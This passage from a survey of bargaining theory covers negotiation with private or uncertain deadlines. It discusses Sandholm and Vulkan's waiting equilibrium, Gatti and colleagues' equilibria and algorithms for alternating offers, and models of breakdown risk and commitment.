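A party at its deadline might try to keep a tenth of the pie by offering the other party 0.9. The other party can refuse and insist on everything. If the first party would otherwise get nothing, it loses nothing by accepting, just as the responder in a one-round game accepts an offer of zero. If the other party expects this, it has no reason to take 0.9. Wittbrodt finds a related pattern in a game where only the proposer knows when the final period has come. In one equilibrium, the proposer repeats its own preferred division until the final period,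 when it may switch to the responder's preferred division. The responder's bargaining power comes from not knowing that the deadline has arrived until the switch reveals it.

If both parties knew both deadlines, waiting would be pointless, because it would be clear from the start who would win. *Reaching Consensus Under a Deadline* (2019) cites a 2014 result by Kwiek that parties with different, commonly known deadlines agree immediately in theory. (Whether negotiators believe that revealing a deadline is safe is a question for experiments.)

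Sandholm and Vulkan also give a protocol that produces the same outcome in dominant strategies, meaning that each party has a best action whatever the other does. A mediator could achieve this by asking both parties for their deadlines, waiting until the earlier one, and then giving the pie to the party that reported the later one. A party whose true deadline is 0.4 gains nothing by reporting 0.7. If the other party reports 0.5, the first wins the pie at 0.5, when the pie is worthless to it. Reporting a deadline earlier than 0.4 can only lose it a pie that it would have won in time. The rule resembles a second-price auction, where the winner pays the loser's bid, except that here the winner waits until the loser's deadline. If the mediator awarded the pie immediately, both parties would claim the latest possible deadline.

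### Discounting, risk and what to tell an agent

According to Sandholm and Vulkan, a party's payoff in most cases does not depend on its discount factor or its attitude to risk. "Payoff" here must mean the share the party receives, since an impatient party values a pie won at time 0.5 less than one won at the start.

Discounting gives a party no reason to concede early, because conceding yields a payoff of zero whenever it happens. But an impatient party might prefer a share of the pie now to the whole pie later, so discounting could make a split possible. We can use the example to calculate how strong the discounting would have to be. Let D be the fraction of a payoff's value that remains at time 1. A party with a deadline of 1 always outlasts the other, so its expected payoff from waiting is (1 − D)/(−ln D).

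| Value remaining at time 1 | Average payoff from waiting, deadline 1 | Average payoff from waiting, deadline 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.949 | 0.487 |
| 0.5 | 0.721 | 0.423 |
| 0.2 | 0.497 | 0.343 |
| 0.1 | 0.391 | 0.297 |

If D is above about 0.2, the party with the latest deadline would rather wait than take half the pie, and the even split unravels as before. If D is lower, even that party would rather take half at once, and an immediate even split can be an equilibrium. For that to happen, the pie would have to lose about four fifths of its value over the period in which deadlines might fall, so "in most cases" is fair here.

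A risk-averse party prefers a certain half of the pie to an even chance of all of it. If a party values a share at its square root, half the pie is worth 0.707 to it. Without discounting, it would then propose an even split if its deadline were below 0.707, and the recipient would accept if its own deadline were below 0.5. The limits shrink by about 30% at each step instead of by half, but they still shrink to zero, because the party with the latest deadline in any group that might settle is certain to outlast the others and so faces no risk. Risk aversion does matter when combined with discounting. With the square-root values, an immediate even split becomes possible once D is below about 0.48.

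Sandholm and Vulkan advise users to give a software agent a discount function rather than a deadline. For example, a user might lose half of a deal's value by time 1 and prefer to finish by time 0.5, but not have to. If the agent treats 0.5 as a firm deadline, it gets 0.423 on average against an opponent whose deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With only the discount function, it gets 0.721 on average because it never has to concede first.

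The advice cannot help a user whose deadline is real. A concert ticket is worthless after the concert, so an agent that holds out past then gains nothing for its owner. If every user followed the advice, nobody would have a deadline, and the parties would again be playing the game with unknown discount factors.

Hurkens and Vulkan (2006), in *Dynamic Matching and Bargaining*, point out that people can often name the date by which they need an agreement more easily than the amount they would pay to have it a day sooner. For this reason, *AAPPeC* (2015), a design for agents that negotiate what a company should pay consumers for personal information, takes a deadline from the user. The consumer's agent then follows a "sit-and-wait" strategy, repeating its initial price until the deadline. Sandholm and Vulkan's theorem predicts this behaviour, but they recommend leaving out the deadline that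 the user supplies here.

### Which assumptions the result needs

The reasoning requires firm deadlines. If a party could still get a fifth of the pie's value from a late agreement, it would have a reason to hold out past its deadline, and the other party could no longer count on a complete concession then. A fixed fallback has a milder effect. A party that could get 0.2 elsewhere would concede only 0.8, but the rest of the reasoning could stay the same if both parties knew about the fallback.

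Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2001), in *Bargaining with Endogenous Deadlines*, analyse a game with complete information in which the parties' own decisions determine both the deadline and how much surplus disappears after it. The equilibrium outcome is always unique, but it can be wasteful, and is always wasteful when the rounds are short enough or the parties are patient enough.

The argument against early splits doesn't depend on how often the parties can communicate. Continuous time matters mainly at the end, because the final concession requires a party to be able to respond at its exact deadline, and under fixed turns it may have to wait for the other to move. Slow communication causes a different problem, which *Bargaining with Deadlines and Imperfect Player Control* (Albert Ma and Michael Manove, 1993) studies in a model with a known common deadline and offers that arrive after a random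 delay. As Hurkens and Vulkan summarise the result, the parties first hold back, then make offers that the other sometimes rejects, and usually agree near the deadline if they agree at all.

With private deadlines, the winner could lose the pie because of a similar delay, since a concession sent at the last moment might arrive too late. The conceding party gets nothing either way, so it has no reason to concede sooner. A patient opponent might therefore want to leave that party a small share to give it a reason to concede earlier.

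Both parties must also know how much there is to divide. Suppose a buyer values a good at 10, the seller's lowest acceptable price is either 4 or 6, and the seller's deadline comes first. If the buyer insists on paying 4, it gains 6 when the seller accepts, but a seller who needs 6 walks away. If it insists on paying 6, either seller accepts and the buyer gains 4. The buyer therefore does better on average by insisting on 4 if the chance that the seller would accept 4 is above two thirds. Trade then fails whenever the seller needs 6, even though the good is worth 10 to the buyer.

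Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, in *Optimal Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Incomplete Information*, point out that Sandholm and Vulkan's model assumes a known surplus and common knowledge of the probabilities of different deadlines. In their own model, each party has private beliefs about the other's deadline and reservation price (the worst price the other would accept). The party with the later deadline still gets the whole surplus, but discounting affects payoffs, unlike in Sandholm and Vulkan's model. They attribute this difference to the opening offers. Their agents also take turns making offers and choose from a fixed family of concession curves, so comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of an unknown surplus.

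With a flat cost of waiting, the result holds only if the cost is small. Suppose each party in the example pays c per unit of time and the pie is worth 1. If c is below 1, every type still prefers to wait, and the even split still unravels. If c is 1.5, a party with a deadline of 0.5 that expects the other party to hold out until the other's deadline would rather give up at the start. By waiting, it would win half the time, for an expected gain of 0.5, but it would wait 0.375 on average, at a cost of 0.5625.

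Even rare obstinate types undermine the result. Suppose party 2 has a one in ten chance of being an obstinate type that asks for half, refuses anything less, and leaves at its own deadline. If only obstinate parties asked for half, party 1 would accept immediately, because holding out would gain it nothing and could lose it the deal. An ordinary party 2 with a deadline below 0.5 would then do better by also asking for half, so waiting is no longer an equilibrium.

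The share of ordinary parties that can successfully copy an obstinate party's demand for half depends on how common obstinacy is. If party 1 holds out until party 2's deadline, it gains half a pie when party 2 is ordinary and concedes, but loses half a pie when party 2 is obstinate and leaves. When the chance of obstinacy is one in ten, party 1 should accept the demand if fewer than one in nine ordinary parties, whatever their deadline, copy it. When the chance is one in a hundred, the limit is one in 99, so there can be very few even splits.

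The two parties must also have no one else to trade with. Hurkens and Vulkan put traders with firm deadlines into a market where random pairs meet, one member of each pair makes an offer, and traders who fail to agree find new partners until their deadlines. Paired traders know each other's deadlines. Suppose there is no discounting and half of all arriving traders have one chance to trade and half have two. In equilibrium every pair agrees, and on average a trader with one chance gets 0.4 of the surplus and a trader with two gets 0.6. The trader with the later deadline has an advantage but no longer takes everything, because a trader who holds out has only one chance left, with a new partner.

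When deadlines vary more widely, two traders who both have plenty of time may refuse to deal with each other and return to the market, hoping to meet someone in a hurry. This delay occurs even though nobody has private information. Hurkens and Vulkan (2015) extend the analysis to traders who don't know their partners' deadlines.

### The war of attrition and the deadline effect

The waiting equilibrium looks like a war of attrition, a contest in which two parties hold out for the same prize and the first to give up loses. In the usual version, waiting is costly and each party chooses when to stop. With a prize of 1, a known cost of c per unit of time for each party and no deadline, there is an equilibrium in which each party gives up at a constant rate of c. At that rate, the expected gain from waiting a moment longer equals the cost of waiting. On average, the contest lasts 1/(2c) and the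 parties' combined waiting costs equal the value of the prize.

In Sandholm and Vulkan's game, the deadlines determine when each party gives up, and without discounting neither party loses anything by waiting. Abreu and colleagues' model of obstinate types is closer to the usual war of attrition because its parties demand less than the whole pie, so a party that waits delays the share it would get by giving in. If both parties demanded nearly the whole pie, they would lose almost nothing by waiting and would give in at rates close to zero.

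Clara Ponsati's 1995 note on the deadline effect, the bunching of agreements just before a deadline, combines a war of attrition with a common deadline. In Hurkens and Vulkan's summary, two parties must choose between two outcomes but prefer different ones, and neither knows exactly how much the outcomes are worth to the other. Each decides how long to wait before giving in. Many concessions come exactly at the deadline, and some may come much earlier. None come just before it, because a party that has waited that long loses almost nothing by waiting a moment more, and the other may give in at the deadline.

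The parties can also miss the deadline, which never happens in the waiting equilibrium. A simplified version of the last moment shows why. Suppose each party gets 1 from its preferred outcome, a private amount between 0 and 1 from the other outcome, and nothing without a deal. Every private amount is equally likely. The parties decide simultaneously whether to give in, and a coin toss picks the outcome if both do. In equilibrium, a party holds out if its private amount is below 0.414, so both hold out and lose the deal about 17% of the time. When deadlines are private and almost never coincide, only one party faces its last moment at a time, and it knows that the other can still wait.

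## Private deadlines in alternating offers

In Sandholm and Vulkan's model, where either agent can make an offer at any time, both wait until the earlier deadline, and the agent with the later deadline gets everything. If the agents have to take turns, a later deadline can be a disadvantage, because the outcome also depends on who makes the last offer.

Suppose a buyer and a seller are dividing a gain from trade of 1. Both have a discount factor of 0.9, the seller has plenty of time, and the buyer walks away once its deadline has passed. The buyer proposes in odd-numbered rounds and the seller in even-numbered ones. If both know the buyer's deadline, this is the game with a known last round. The buyer gets 0.91 if its deadline is round 3, because it then makes the last offer. It gets only 0.1 if its deadline is round 2 and 0.181 if it is round 4, because the seller makes the last offer in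 those cases.

Now suppose only the buyer knows its deadline. Much of the work on this case comes from Nicola Gatti and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano, who want to design software agents that trade for their users. In their models, the seller knows the probability of each possible deadline, and everything about the seller is common knowledge.

### Why backward induction gets stuck

Suppose the buyer's deadline is either round 2 (the early buyer) or round 3 (the late buyer), and the seller thinks the chance of an early buyer is 0.6.

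If the talks reach round 3, only the late buyer is still there, and it takes the whole gain. In round 2, the seller has two sensible demands. It can ask for everything, which only the early buyer accepts, or for 0.1, which the late buyer also accepts because waiting for the whole gain is worth 0.9 to it. Asking for everything is better if the chance of an early buyer is above 0.1.

The relevant probability is the seller's estimate in round 2, after it has seen the opening offer. That estimate depends on what each buyer would have offered in round 1, which depends in turn on how the seller will respond in round 2. Backward induction works from the last round to the first, but beliefs develop from the first round to the last, so strategies and beliefs must be worked out together.

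Keeping the initial belief throughout leads to an offer that the late buyer would not make. The seller would ask for everything in round 2 and expect 0.6, which is worth 0.54 to it in round 1, so both buyers would open by offering 0.54. That would leave the late buyer with only 0.46, when it could get 0.81 by waiting for round 3.

In their work on negotiation over several issues, Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings used a procedure that finds the best strategies under the initial beliefs and then chooses later beliefs to fit them. *Bilateral bargaining with one-sided uncertain reserve prices* (An, Gatti and Lesser, 2012) gives a five-round example in which this procedure fails. The uncertainty in the example is about the buyer's reserve price, the most it would pay, which is 90 with probability 0.8 and 70 otherwise. The seller would accept anything above 10, and the discount factors are 0.7 for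 the seller and 0.8 for the buyer.

Under the procedure, the seller opens by asking for 52.79, which only a buyer with a reserve price of 90 is supposed to accept. If the buyer refuses, the seller concludes that the buyer's reserve price is 70. A buyer with a reserve price of 90 therefore does better to refuse and offer 41.92, as a buyer known to have a reserve price of 70 would. The seller will accept, giving the buyer a payoff of 30.77, against 29.77 from accepting the opening demand.

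The gain is small, but it means the strategies are not a sequential equilibrium. An and colleagues find the same flaw when the seller doesn't know how much weight the buyer puts on each of two issues. *Alternating-Offers Bargaining with One-Sided Uncertain Deadlines* (Gatti, Di Giunta and Marino, 2008) had already reported this flaw for uncertain deadlines.

### When no pure strategy works

In *Alternating-Offers Bargaining Under One-Sided Uncertainty on Deadlines*, Di Giunta and Gatti (2006) extended backward induction to find pure-strategy sequential equilibria, in which neither party chooses between actions at random, where they exist. They also proved that for some parameter values no such equilibrium exists, whatever the seller believes after an unexpected offer. This differs from Rubinstein's game with an unknown discount factor, where the freedom to choose those beliefs produced too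 many equilibria.

The example with deadlines in rounds 2 and 3 has this problem. There are three cases to check:

- **Both buyers make the same offer, and the seller accepts.** The offer tells the seller nothing, so it accepts only if it gets at least 0.54. The late buyer would do better to wait until round 3. It can do this whatever the seller believes.
- **Both buyers make the same offer, and the seller refuses.** The seller then asks for everything in round 2, and the early buyer gets nothing. The early buyer would do better to open with slightly more than 0.9. The seller would accept this whatever it believed, because waiting can never be worth more than 0.9 to it.
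- **The buyers make different offers.** The early buyer's offer gives it away, so it can keep at most 0.1. If the seller refuses the late buyer's offer, it asks for only 0.1 in round 2, having concluded that the buyer is late. The early buyer could therefore copy the late buyer's offer and get 0.9 a round later, worth 0.81. If the seller accepts the late buyer's offer, copying it is worth at least as much, since the late buyer would never settle for less than 0.81.

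The late buyer can't use an offer to prove that it has more time, because both buyers discount at the same rate and any agreement reached by round 2 is worth the same to both. What they can do differs only in that the late buyer can stay until round 3.

Whether a pure-strategy equilibrium exists depends on how likely the buyer is to be early. If that probability is 0.2, both the early and the late buyer can offer 0.18. The late buyer then keeps 0.82, slightly more than the 0.81 it would get by waiting. If the probability is above 0.211, the seller demands so much that the late buyer would rather wait, and no pure-strategy equilibrium exists unless the seller is certain that the buyer is early.

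Whether a pure-strategy equilibrium exists also depends on where the deadlines fall. If the late buyer's deadline is round 4 instead of round 3, one exists whatever the seller's initial belief. With a 0.6 chance of an early buyer, both buyers open by offering about 0.832. The seller now makes the last offer to either buyer, so the late buyer could get only 0.081 by waiting until round 3 and has no reason to hold out.

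*Bilateral Bargaining with One-Sided Two-Type Uncertainty*, by An, Gatti and Lesser, shows that uncertainty about reserve prices can cause the same problem. In its two-round example, the buyer makes the first offer, both discount factors are 0.6, and the seller would accept anything above 10. The buyer's reserve price is 100 with probability 0.7 and 30 otherwise.

If both types make the same offer, the seller can refuse it and ask for 100 in round 2, so it won't accept less than 47.8. The buyer with a reserve price of 30 can't pay that. If the types make different offers, the buyer with a reserve price of 100 has to pay 64, for a gain of 36. The seller refuses the other type's offer and asks for 30 in round 2. The buyer with a reserve price of 100 could therefore make the other type's offer and pay 30 a round later, for a gain of 70 × 0.6 = 42 instead of 36.

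When the lower reserve price is 60 instead of 30, the same game has two pure-strategy equilibria. One is a pooling equilibrium, which is possible because both types can now afford 47.8. In the other, the types separate. The seller would ask for 60 in round 2, so the buyer with the higher reserve price would gain only 24 by copying the other type. The formulas give a separating equilibrium for lower reserve prices down to 40 and no pure-strategy equilibrium below that.

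### Bluffing restores an equilibrium

Gatti proved that the game with one private deadline always has an equilibrium if the parties can randomise. The proof uses two choice rules. One prescribes a definite action at each time point, and the other prescribes probabilities for several actions. Each rule can produce an equilibrium only under certain conditions on the parameters. Exactly one rule applies at each time point, so the rules can always be combined into a complete equilibrium.

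The three-round example shows how randomising can help. With a 0.6 chance of an early buyer, the following strategies are an equilibrium:

1. The late buyer opens by offering the seller nothing. The early buyer usually offers 0.9, which the seller accepts, but it copies the late buyer about 7.4% of the time.
2. After an offer of nothing, the chance that the buyer is early is 0.6 × 0.074 = 0.044 against 0.4 for the late buyer, or one in ten. The seller refuses, and in round 2 it is indifferent between asking for everything and asking for 0.1.
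3. The seller asks for 0.1 about 12.3% of the time and for everything otherwise.
4. If the seller asks for everything, the early buyer accepts. The late buyer refuses and takes the whole gain in round 3.

The probabilities keep each randomising party indifferent. An early buyer that bluffs gets a share worth 0.81 with probability 0.123, for an average of 0.1, the same as it keeps by offering 0.9. The late buyer gets 0.81 whichever demand the seller makes. If the buyer makes any other opening offer below 0.9, the seller infers that the buyer is early and refuses.

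Compare the average payoffs with those when the seller knows the buyer's deadline:

| | Early buyer | Late buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller knows the deadline | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.576 |
| Deadline is private | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.540 |

In this equilibrium, keeping the deadline private doesn't help a buyer with an early deadline, because the seller rarely gives in to a bluff. A buyer with a late deadline is worse off, because early buyers can bluff and so the seller doesn't immediately believe that the late buyer has more time. About 35% of the time, the parties don't agree until round 3.

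A small change in the seller's belief can greatly change the early buyer's payoff. When the seller puts the chance of an early buyer just below 0.211, the early buyer can pass for a late one and get 0.81. Just above 0.211, the early buyer gets 0.1 in the equilibrium with bluffing. The late buyer gets 0.81 in both cases.

### Working backward with two rules

Gatti turns the existence proof into an algorithm. It starts at the last possible deadline and moves back to the opening offer. At each time point, it finds the rule whose conditions hold and applies that rule's actions or probabilities. The results at later time points determine what each party can expect from refusing an offer.

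In the three-round example, a backward calculation can get past the circularity because it can work out the belief needed for indifference before it knows how the talks began:

1. In round 3, the late buyer takes everything.
2. In round 2, the seller asks for 0.1 if the chance of an early buyer is below 0.1 and for everything if it is above. At exactly 0.1, it can randomise.
3. In round 1, the buyers can make the same acceptable offer if the initial chance of an early buyer is at most 0.211. If it is higher, the early buyer bluffs just often enough to bring the seller's belief down to 0.1 after an offer of nothing.

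For example, the early buyer bluffs about 26% of the time if the initial chance is 0.3, and about 1.2% of the time if it is 0.9. In both cases, the seller's belief after seeing the bluff is 0.1. The cut-off at 0.211 is specific to this game, but it shows how a definite offer can be right under one condition and randomising under the opposite condition.

Utilities are linear when each party's payoff is a weighted sum of what it gets on each issue, so the value of one issue doesn't depend on how the parties settle another. With linear utilities, the algorithm's running time is O(mT), where m is the number of issues and T is the length of the bargaining in rounds. For large problems, doubling either m or T should therefore roughly double the running time.

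When there are several issues, each offer covers all of them. The proposer has to give the other side enough to accept while giving up as little of its own payoff as possible. An and colleagues describe a simple method for a proposer that knows the weights, which is to concede first on the issue where it loses the least payoff for each unit the other side gains. If a buyer gives delivery and price equal weight but the seller cares nine times as much about price, the buyer should give way on price before delivery.

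The running time is asymptotically independent of the number of possible deadlines. A seller that thinks the buyer might leave in any of 50 rounds therefore needs about as much computation as one that considers only two possible deadlines, provided the latest possible deadline is the same. An and colleagues attribute the speed to a specific structure that uncertainty about deadlines gives the problem and other kinds of uncertainty do not.

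Private deadlines should be simpler to handle than private discount factors. Types that differ only in their deadlines assign the same value to any given agreement until the first possible deadline, while types with different discount factors value even a one-round delay differently. Gatti's result also requires the seller's parameters to be common knowledge, so it does not cover talks in which both parties have private deadlines.

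### Adding other kinds of private information

Ceppi, Gatti and Iuliano (2011), in *Solving Strategic Bargaining with Arbitrary One–Sided Uncertainty*, allow the buyer's discount factor, reserve price and deadline all to be private. Each combination of these values is a separate buyer type, so a seller unsure between two discount factors and two deadlines may have to consider four types.

A price can take infinitely many values, so a computer can't list every strategy. Ceppi and colleagues therefore reduce the problem to a finite game. They first derive strategies and beliefs in which, as long as nobody deviates, each party chooses from a finite list of offers. They leave the probabilities of those offers as unknowns. They then prove that there are always values of the unknowns that make the strategies and beliefs a sequential equilibrium, and use an algorithm to search for them.

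The finite game excludes offers that would be irrational in equilibrium. No buyer type offers more than it would if the seller knew its type. Neither party refuses an offer and then proposes one that would give it the same payoff or less a round later. The game also excludes a buyer type once its deadline has passed, or once the buyer has made a more generous offer than that type would make.

The algorithm is a version of Lemke's algorithm, which moves between candidate solutions much as the simplex method does in linear programming. Ceppi and colleagues add small perturbations so that it can find a sequential equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium that is not sequential, a party may rely on threats it would not carry out.

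With only two types, the running time is polynomial in the length of the talks. With more types, the number of possible sequences of offers grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Ceppi and colleagues report these average times, in seconds, over ten games of each size:

| Rounds | 2 types | 3 types | 4 types | 5 types | 6 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | under 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 3.47 | 930 |
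| 8 | under 0.01 | 1.32 | 32.9 | 1,891 | over an hour |
| 10 | under 0.01 | 15.2 | 2,734 | over an hour | over an hour |
| 14 | under 0.01 | 3,146 | over an hour | over an hour | over an hour |
| 100 | 1.55 | over an hour | over an hour | over an hour | over an hour |
| 500 | 176 | over an hour | over an hour | over an hour | over an hour |

A faster computer would raise these limits only slightly. With four types, going from eight rounds to ten multiplied the computing time by 83, so a computer 100 times as fast could handle only about two more rounds in the same time. For larger games, Ceppi and colleagues recommend computing approximate equilibria or simplifying the game.

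### Searching for pure strategies

For uncertainty about the buyer's reserve price, the 2012 paper by An and colleagues instead looks only for equilibria in pure strategies. Without randomising, each buyer type either accepts the seller's offer or refuses it, so the seller's belief can change in only finitely many ways. For each possible change, the algorithm solves the rest of the game, calculates the best current offers, and checks that no type would gain by copying another or by making an unexpected offer.

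If the buyer could be any of nine types, 512 subsets of those types might refuse the seller's offer. Most of these subsets can't occur in equilibrium, because a buyer with a higher reserve price loses more from delay. If one type accepts an offer, every type with a higher reserve price must accept it too. Any types that refuse must therefore be those with the lowest reserve prices, which leaves at most nine possible subsets when at least one type refuses. A similar argument limits the possibilities when the buyer makes the offer.

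The method carries over to private discount factors, with the least patient types accepting first. In both versions, the seller concludes from any unexpected move that it faces the weakest type, the buyer with the highest reserve price or the lowest discount factor. The same optimistic beliefs supported many equilibria in the game without a deadline. An and colleagues choose them because they deter deviations most strongly, so strategies that fail under these beliefs would fail under any others.

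For four types and ten rounds, the search takes an average of 1.8 seconds to find all the equilibria it recognises, while the method of Ceppi and colleagues takes 2,734 seconds to find one. For nine types and 14 rounds, the search takes 30 seconds to find the first equilibrium and 177 seconds to find all of them. The two papers used different computers and different sets of games, but hardware can't explain a gap this large. The search time still grows exponentially with the length of the talks, and the search returns nothing if every equilibrium requires randomising.

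An and colleagues found at least one pure-strategy equilibrium in about 99.7% of their randomly generated games. Nearly all the exceptions were games with only two rounds. Between 2% and 5% of two-round games had no such equilibrium.

One of their worked examples suggests that the search may accept strategies that are not equilibria. In this three-round game, the buyer's reserve price is 100, 60 or 50, and they report two equilibria. The seller opens by asking for 49.2 in both. Buyers with reserve prices of 100 and 60 accept in the first, but only the buyer with a reserve price of 100 accepts in the second. At 49.2, the buyer with a reserve price of 60 is indifferent between accepting and rejecting. If the seller in the second case asked for 49.1 instead, that buyer would accept and the seller's average payoff would rise from 23.2 to about 28.6, so the second set of strategies is not an equilibrium.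 If the algorithm often accepts cases like this, the reported number of equilibria, which averages 155 for nine types and 14 rounds, is too high, and the 99.7% figure may also be too high.

Even if the figure is right for reserve prices, it provides little evidence about private deadlines. The example with deadlines in rounds 2 and 3 has just two types and three rounds, yet it has no pure-strategy equilibrium when the probability that the buyer has the earlier deadline is between 0.211 and 1. An agent limited to pure strategies would therefore have no equilibrium to play for most possible beliefs.

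## A common deadline whose date is uncertain

Sometimes neither party knows when the talks will end. A government might impose a settlement, or the negotiators might get fed up and walk away at an unpredictable moment, a possibility that Muthoo (2009) raises in *Risk of Breakdown*. If both parties assign the same probabilities to the possible dates, neither has private information to hide or bluff about, as one party does when the deadline is private. They then agree at once, unless something besides the uncertainty gives them a reason to wait.

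### A constant chance of breakdown

Suppose the talks end with probability q after every refusal, leaving both parties with nothing. This risk has the same effect as a discount factor of 1 − q. If the parties are also impatient, with a common discount factor d, their combined discount factor is d(1 − q), and the first mover's share in the game without a fixed deadline is 1/(1 + d(1 − q)).

With q = 0.05 and perfectly patient parties, the first mover gets 1/1.95, or 0.513, and the other party accepts immediately. If the parties refused every offer, the talks would last 20 rounds on average. If both knew the talks would last exactly 20 rounds, party 2 would make the last offer and get the whole pie. A constant chance of breakdown removes this advantage because neither party knows who will make the last offer.

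*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares two bargaining models. The pressure to agree comes from impatience in the first and from the risk of breakdown in the second. Each model has a unique equilibrium, and its outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution as the pressure to agree becomes negligible. The Nash solution is the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over what they would get without a deal.

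A short calculation shows why this happens when the pressure comes from breakdown. Let u₁ and u₂ be the values that the parties put on their shares, with no deal worth zero. Party 1 asks for x when it proposes and gets y when party 2 proposes. Each responder must be just willing to accept, so

u₁(y) = (1 − q)u₁(x) and u₂(1 − x) = (1 − q)u₂(1 − y).

It follows that u₁(x)u₂(1 − x) = u₁(y)u₂(1 − y), so the two offers give the same product of gains. If that product has a single peak, the division that maximizes it lies between x and y. As q shrinks, both offers converge to that division.

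For example, suppose party 1 is risk-neutral and party 2 is risk-averse, valuing a share at its square root. The product is largest when party 1 gets two thirds of the pie. With q = 0.05, party 1 asks for 0.684 and party 2 offers it 0.649. Party 2 gets the smaller share because it is less willing to gamble on the next round. In the model with impatience, the gains have to reflect how each party feels about delay instead of risk, so a negotiator who is patient but afraid of risk could do well in that model and badly in this one.

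### A chance that rises over time

A deadline often becomes more likely to arrive as the talks go on. This changes the terms of the agreement, but not when the parties reach it.

With a known deadline of n rounds, the first mover's share is 1 − d + d² − … up to n terms. When n is uncertain, the next round is worth something only if it takes place, so each power of d is multiplied by the probability that the talks last that long. The sum equals the probability-weighted average of the shares under each possible deadline. With d = 0.9, the first mover would get 0.91 if the deadline were round 3 and 0.181 if it were round 4. If the two are equally likely, the first mover gets 0.546. Announcing the true date before the talks would help one party and hurt the other but not change either party's average share.

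The proposer's position gets stronger as the end approaches. Suppose the parties are perfectly patient and think each of rounds 1 to 10 is equally likely to be the last. A refusal then has a one in ten chance of ending the talks in round 1 and a one in two chance in round 9, and it is certain to end them in round 10. The proposer would get 0.556 of the pie in round 2, 0.667 in round 8, and all of it in round 10. The parties never reach these later rounds, because they settle on an even split in round 1.

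If the parties differ in patience, the likely date of the deadline also affects the terms. Let r₁ and r₂ be their discount rates per unit of time, and let E be the average fraction of a payoff's value that remains when the deadline arrives, calculated at the average of the two rates. As the rounds become very short, party 1's share tends to

E × 1/2 + (1 − E) × r₂/(r₁ + r₂).

The second fraction is party 1's share when there is no deadline. Losing the deal hurts both parties equally, so a deadline that is likely to come soon moves the division towards one half. If the discount factors per unit of time are 0.9 for party 1 and 0.5 for party 2, party 1 gets 0.868 without a deadline and 0.565 if the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first unit.

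### When refusing an offer sets a floor

Uncertainty about the date can cause long delays if the parties also find it hard to back down. *Deadline Effects and Inefficient Delay in Bargaining with Endogenous Commitment* (Fershtman and Seidmann, 1993) analyses a rule under which a party that has refused an offer can never accept a worse one. A union leader who turns down a 4% raise, for instance, would find it hard to justify 3% to the members a month later. If the deadline is fixed and the parties are patient enough, this rule delays agreement until the deadline.

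*Bargaining with Commitment Under an Uncertain Deadline* (Calabuig, Cunyat and Olcina, 2006) combines the rule with a random end to the talks. A coin toss decides who proposes in each round. After a refusal, the parties learn with probability q that they have one round left. Another coin toss then decides who makes a final take-it-or-leave-it offer. The parties therefore have a last chance to agree, which they would not have in a sudden breakdown. What each can get in that last round depends on the offers it has refused.

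Suppose party 1 has refused an offer of z₁ and party 2 an offer of z₂. In the last round, the proposer has to give the other party only the amount that party refused. Party 1 therefore gets 1 − z₂ if it proposes and z₁ if it doesn't, for an average of (1 + z₁ − z₂)/2. Refusing a generous offer raises a party's average payoff in the last round, which makes generous offers risky for the proposer.

Take q = 0.05 and d = 0.99, with no offers refused so far:

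1. A party that avoids any agreement until the last round can expect 0.5 when that round comes. Allowing for the wait, this is worth 0.420 now.
2. If party 2 refuses an offer of x, its floor rises to x, and waiting becomes worth at least 0.420 × (1 + x).
3. Party 2 therefore refuses anything below 0.725.
4. Party 1 could keep at most 0.275 by making an acceptable offer. It does better to offer nothing and wait for 0.420.

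Without the rule, party 2 would accept 0.495 in the same situation, and the talks would end immediately.

For q = 0.05, this reasoning rules out an ordinary agreement in the opening round whenever d is above about 0.984. Ruling one out in later rounds requires d to be closer to 1, because the parties might raise their offers gradually until one is acceptable. Calabuig and colleagues show that an offer the other party refuses in equilibrium can exceed its existing floor by at most 2(1 − d)(1 − q)/q. With q = 0.05, that limit is 0.038 of the pie if d is 0.999 and 0.0038 if d is 0.9999. The paper's bounds then exclude an ordinary agreement for the first 12 rounds when d is 0.999 and for the first 130 when d is 0.9999.

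Over that stretch, the parties settle only in the last round. If the opening round is round 0, they agree in round t with probability q(1 − q)ᵗ. With q = 0.05, this is 5% in round 0 and 3% in round 10. The chance that they have not settled is 36% after 20 rounds and 8% after 50. If they kept waiting for the last round indefinitely, they would go through an average of 19 rounds without agreement before settling.

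These delays are long, but they need not waste much of the pie. Each party can guarantee itself the value of waiting, so the loss from delay is at most 16% of the pie when d is 0.99 and 1.9% when d is 0.999. As the parties become more patient, delay becomes more certain but the loss from it shrinks.

The theorem also provides little information about talks with very frequent offers. Halving the length of a round roughly halves both 1 − d and q, so the bounds cover about the same number of rounds but only about half as much time. The important factor is how patient the parties are compared with how soon they expect the deadline.

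Without a deadline, immediate agreement on Rubinstein's division can be an equilibrium under Fershtman and Seidmann's rule. Calabuig and colleagues show that even a very small chance of a deadline eliminates this equilibrium if the parties are patient enough.

The result depends on how firmly the rule binds. In Calabuig, Cunyat and Olcina (2004), *Partially revocable commitments in a negotiation with a deadline*, only the seller has a floor, and it can accept less, down to some limit, by taking a penalty for each unit it gives up. If the penalty is 0.5 per unit, the buyer can offer a third of the floor in the last round, and the penalty for accepting leaves the seller with a payoff of zero. If the seller can go that low, a high floor doesn't raise its last-round payoff, and there is an equilibrium with immediate agreement. The seller still gets at least half the pie on average.

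If the seller can't go that low and the parties are patient, they agree immediately when the seller proposes, but when the buyer proposes they agree only in the last round. The paper gives the chance of agreement in round t as q(1 − q)ᵗ/2, which does not fit these strategies. The seller proposes in the opening round half the time, so with q = 0.05 the chance of agreement in that round is 52.5%. The parties wait less than one round on average, compared with 19 when both have floors they can't lower, so delays are long only when both sides are committed.

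### Obstinate types near an uncertain deadline

In *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (Fanning, 2016), the deadline is random and each party has a small chance of being an obstinate type. Ordinary parties imitate the obstinate types to keep a reputation for obstinacy, so they wait for the other side to give in, as in the model of obstinate types with unknown discount factors.

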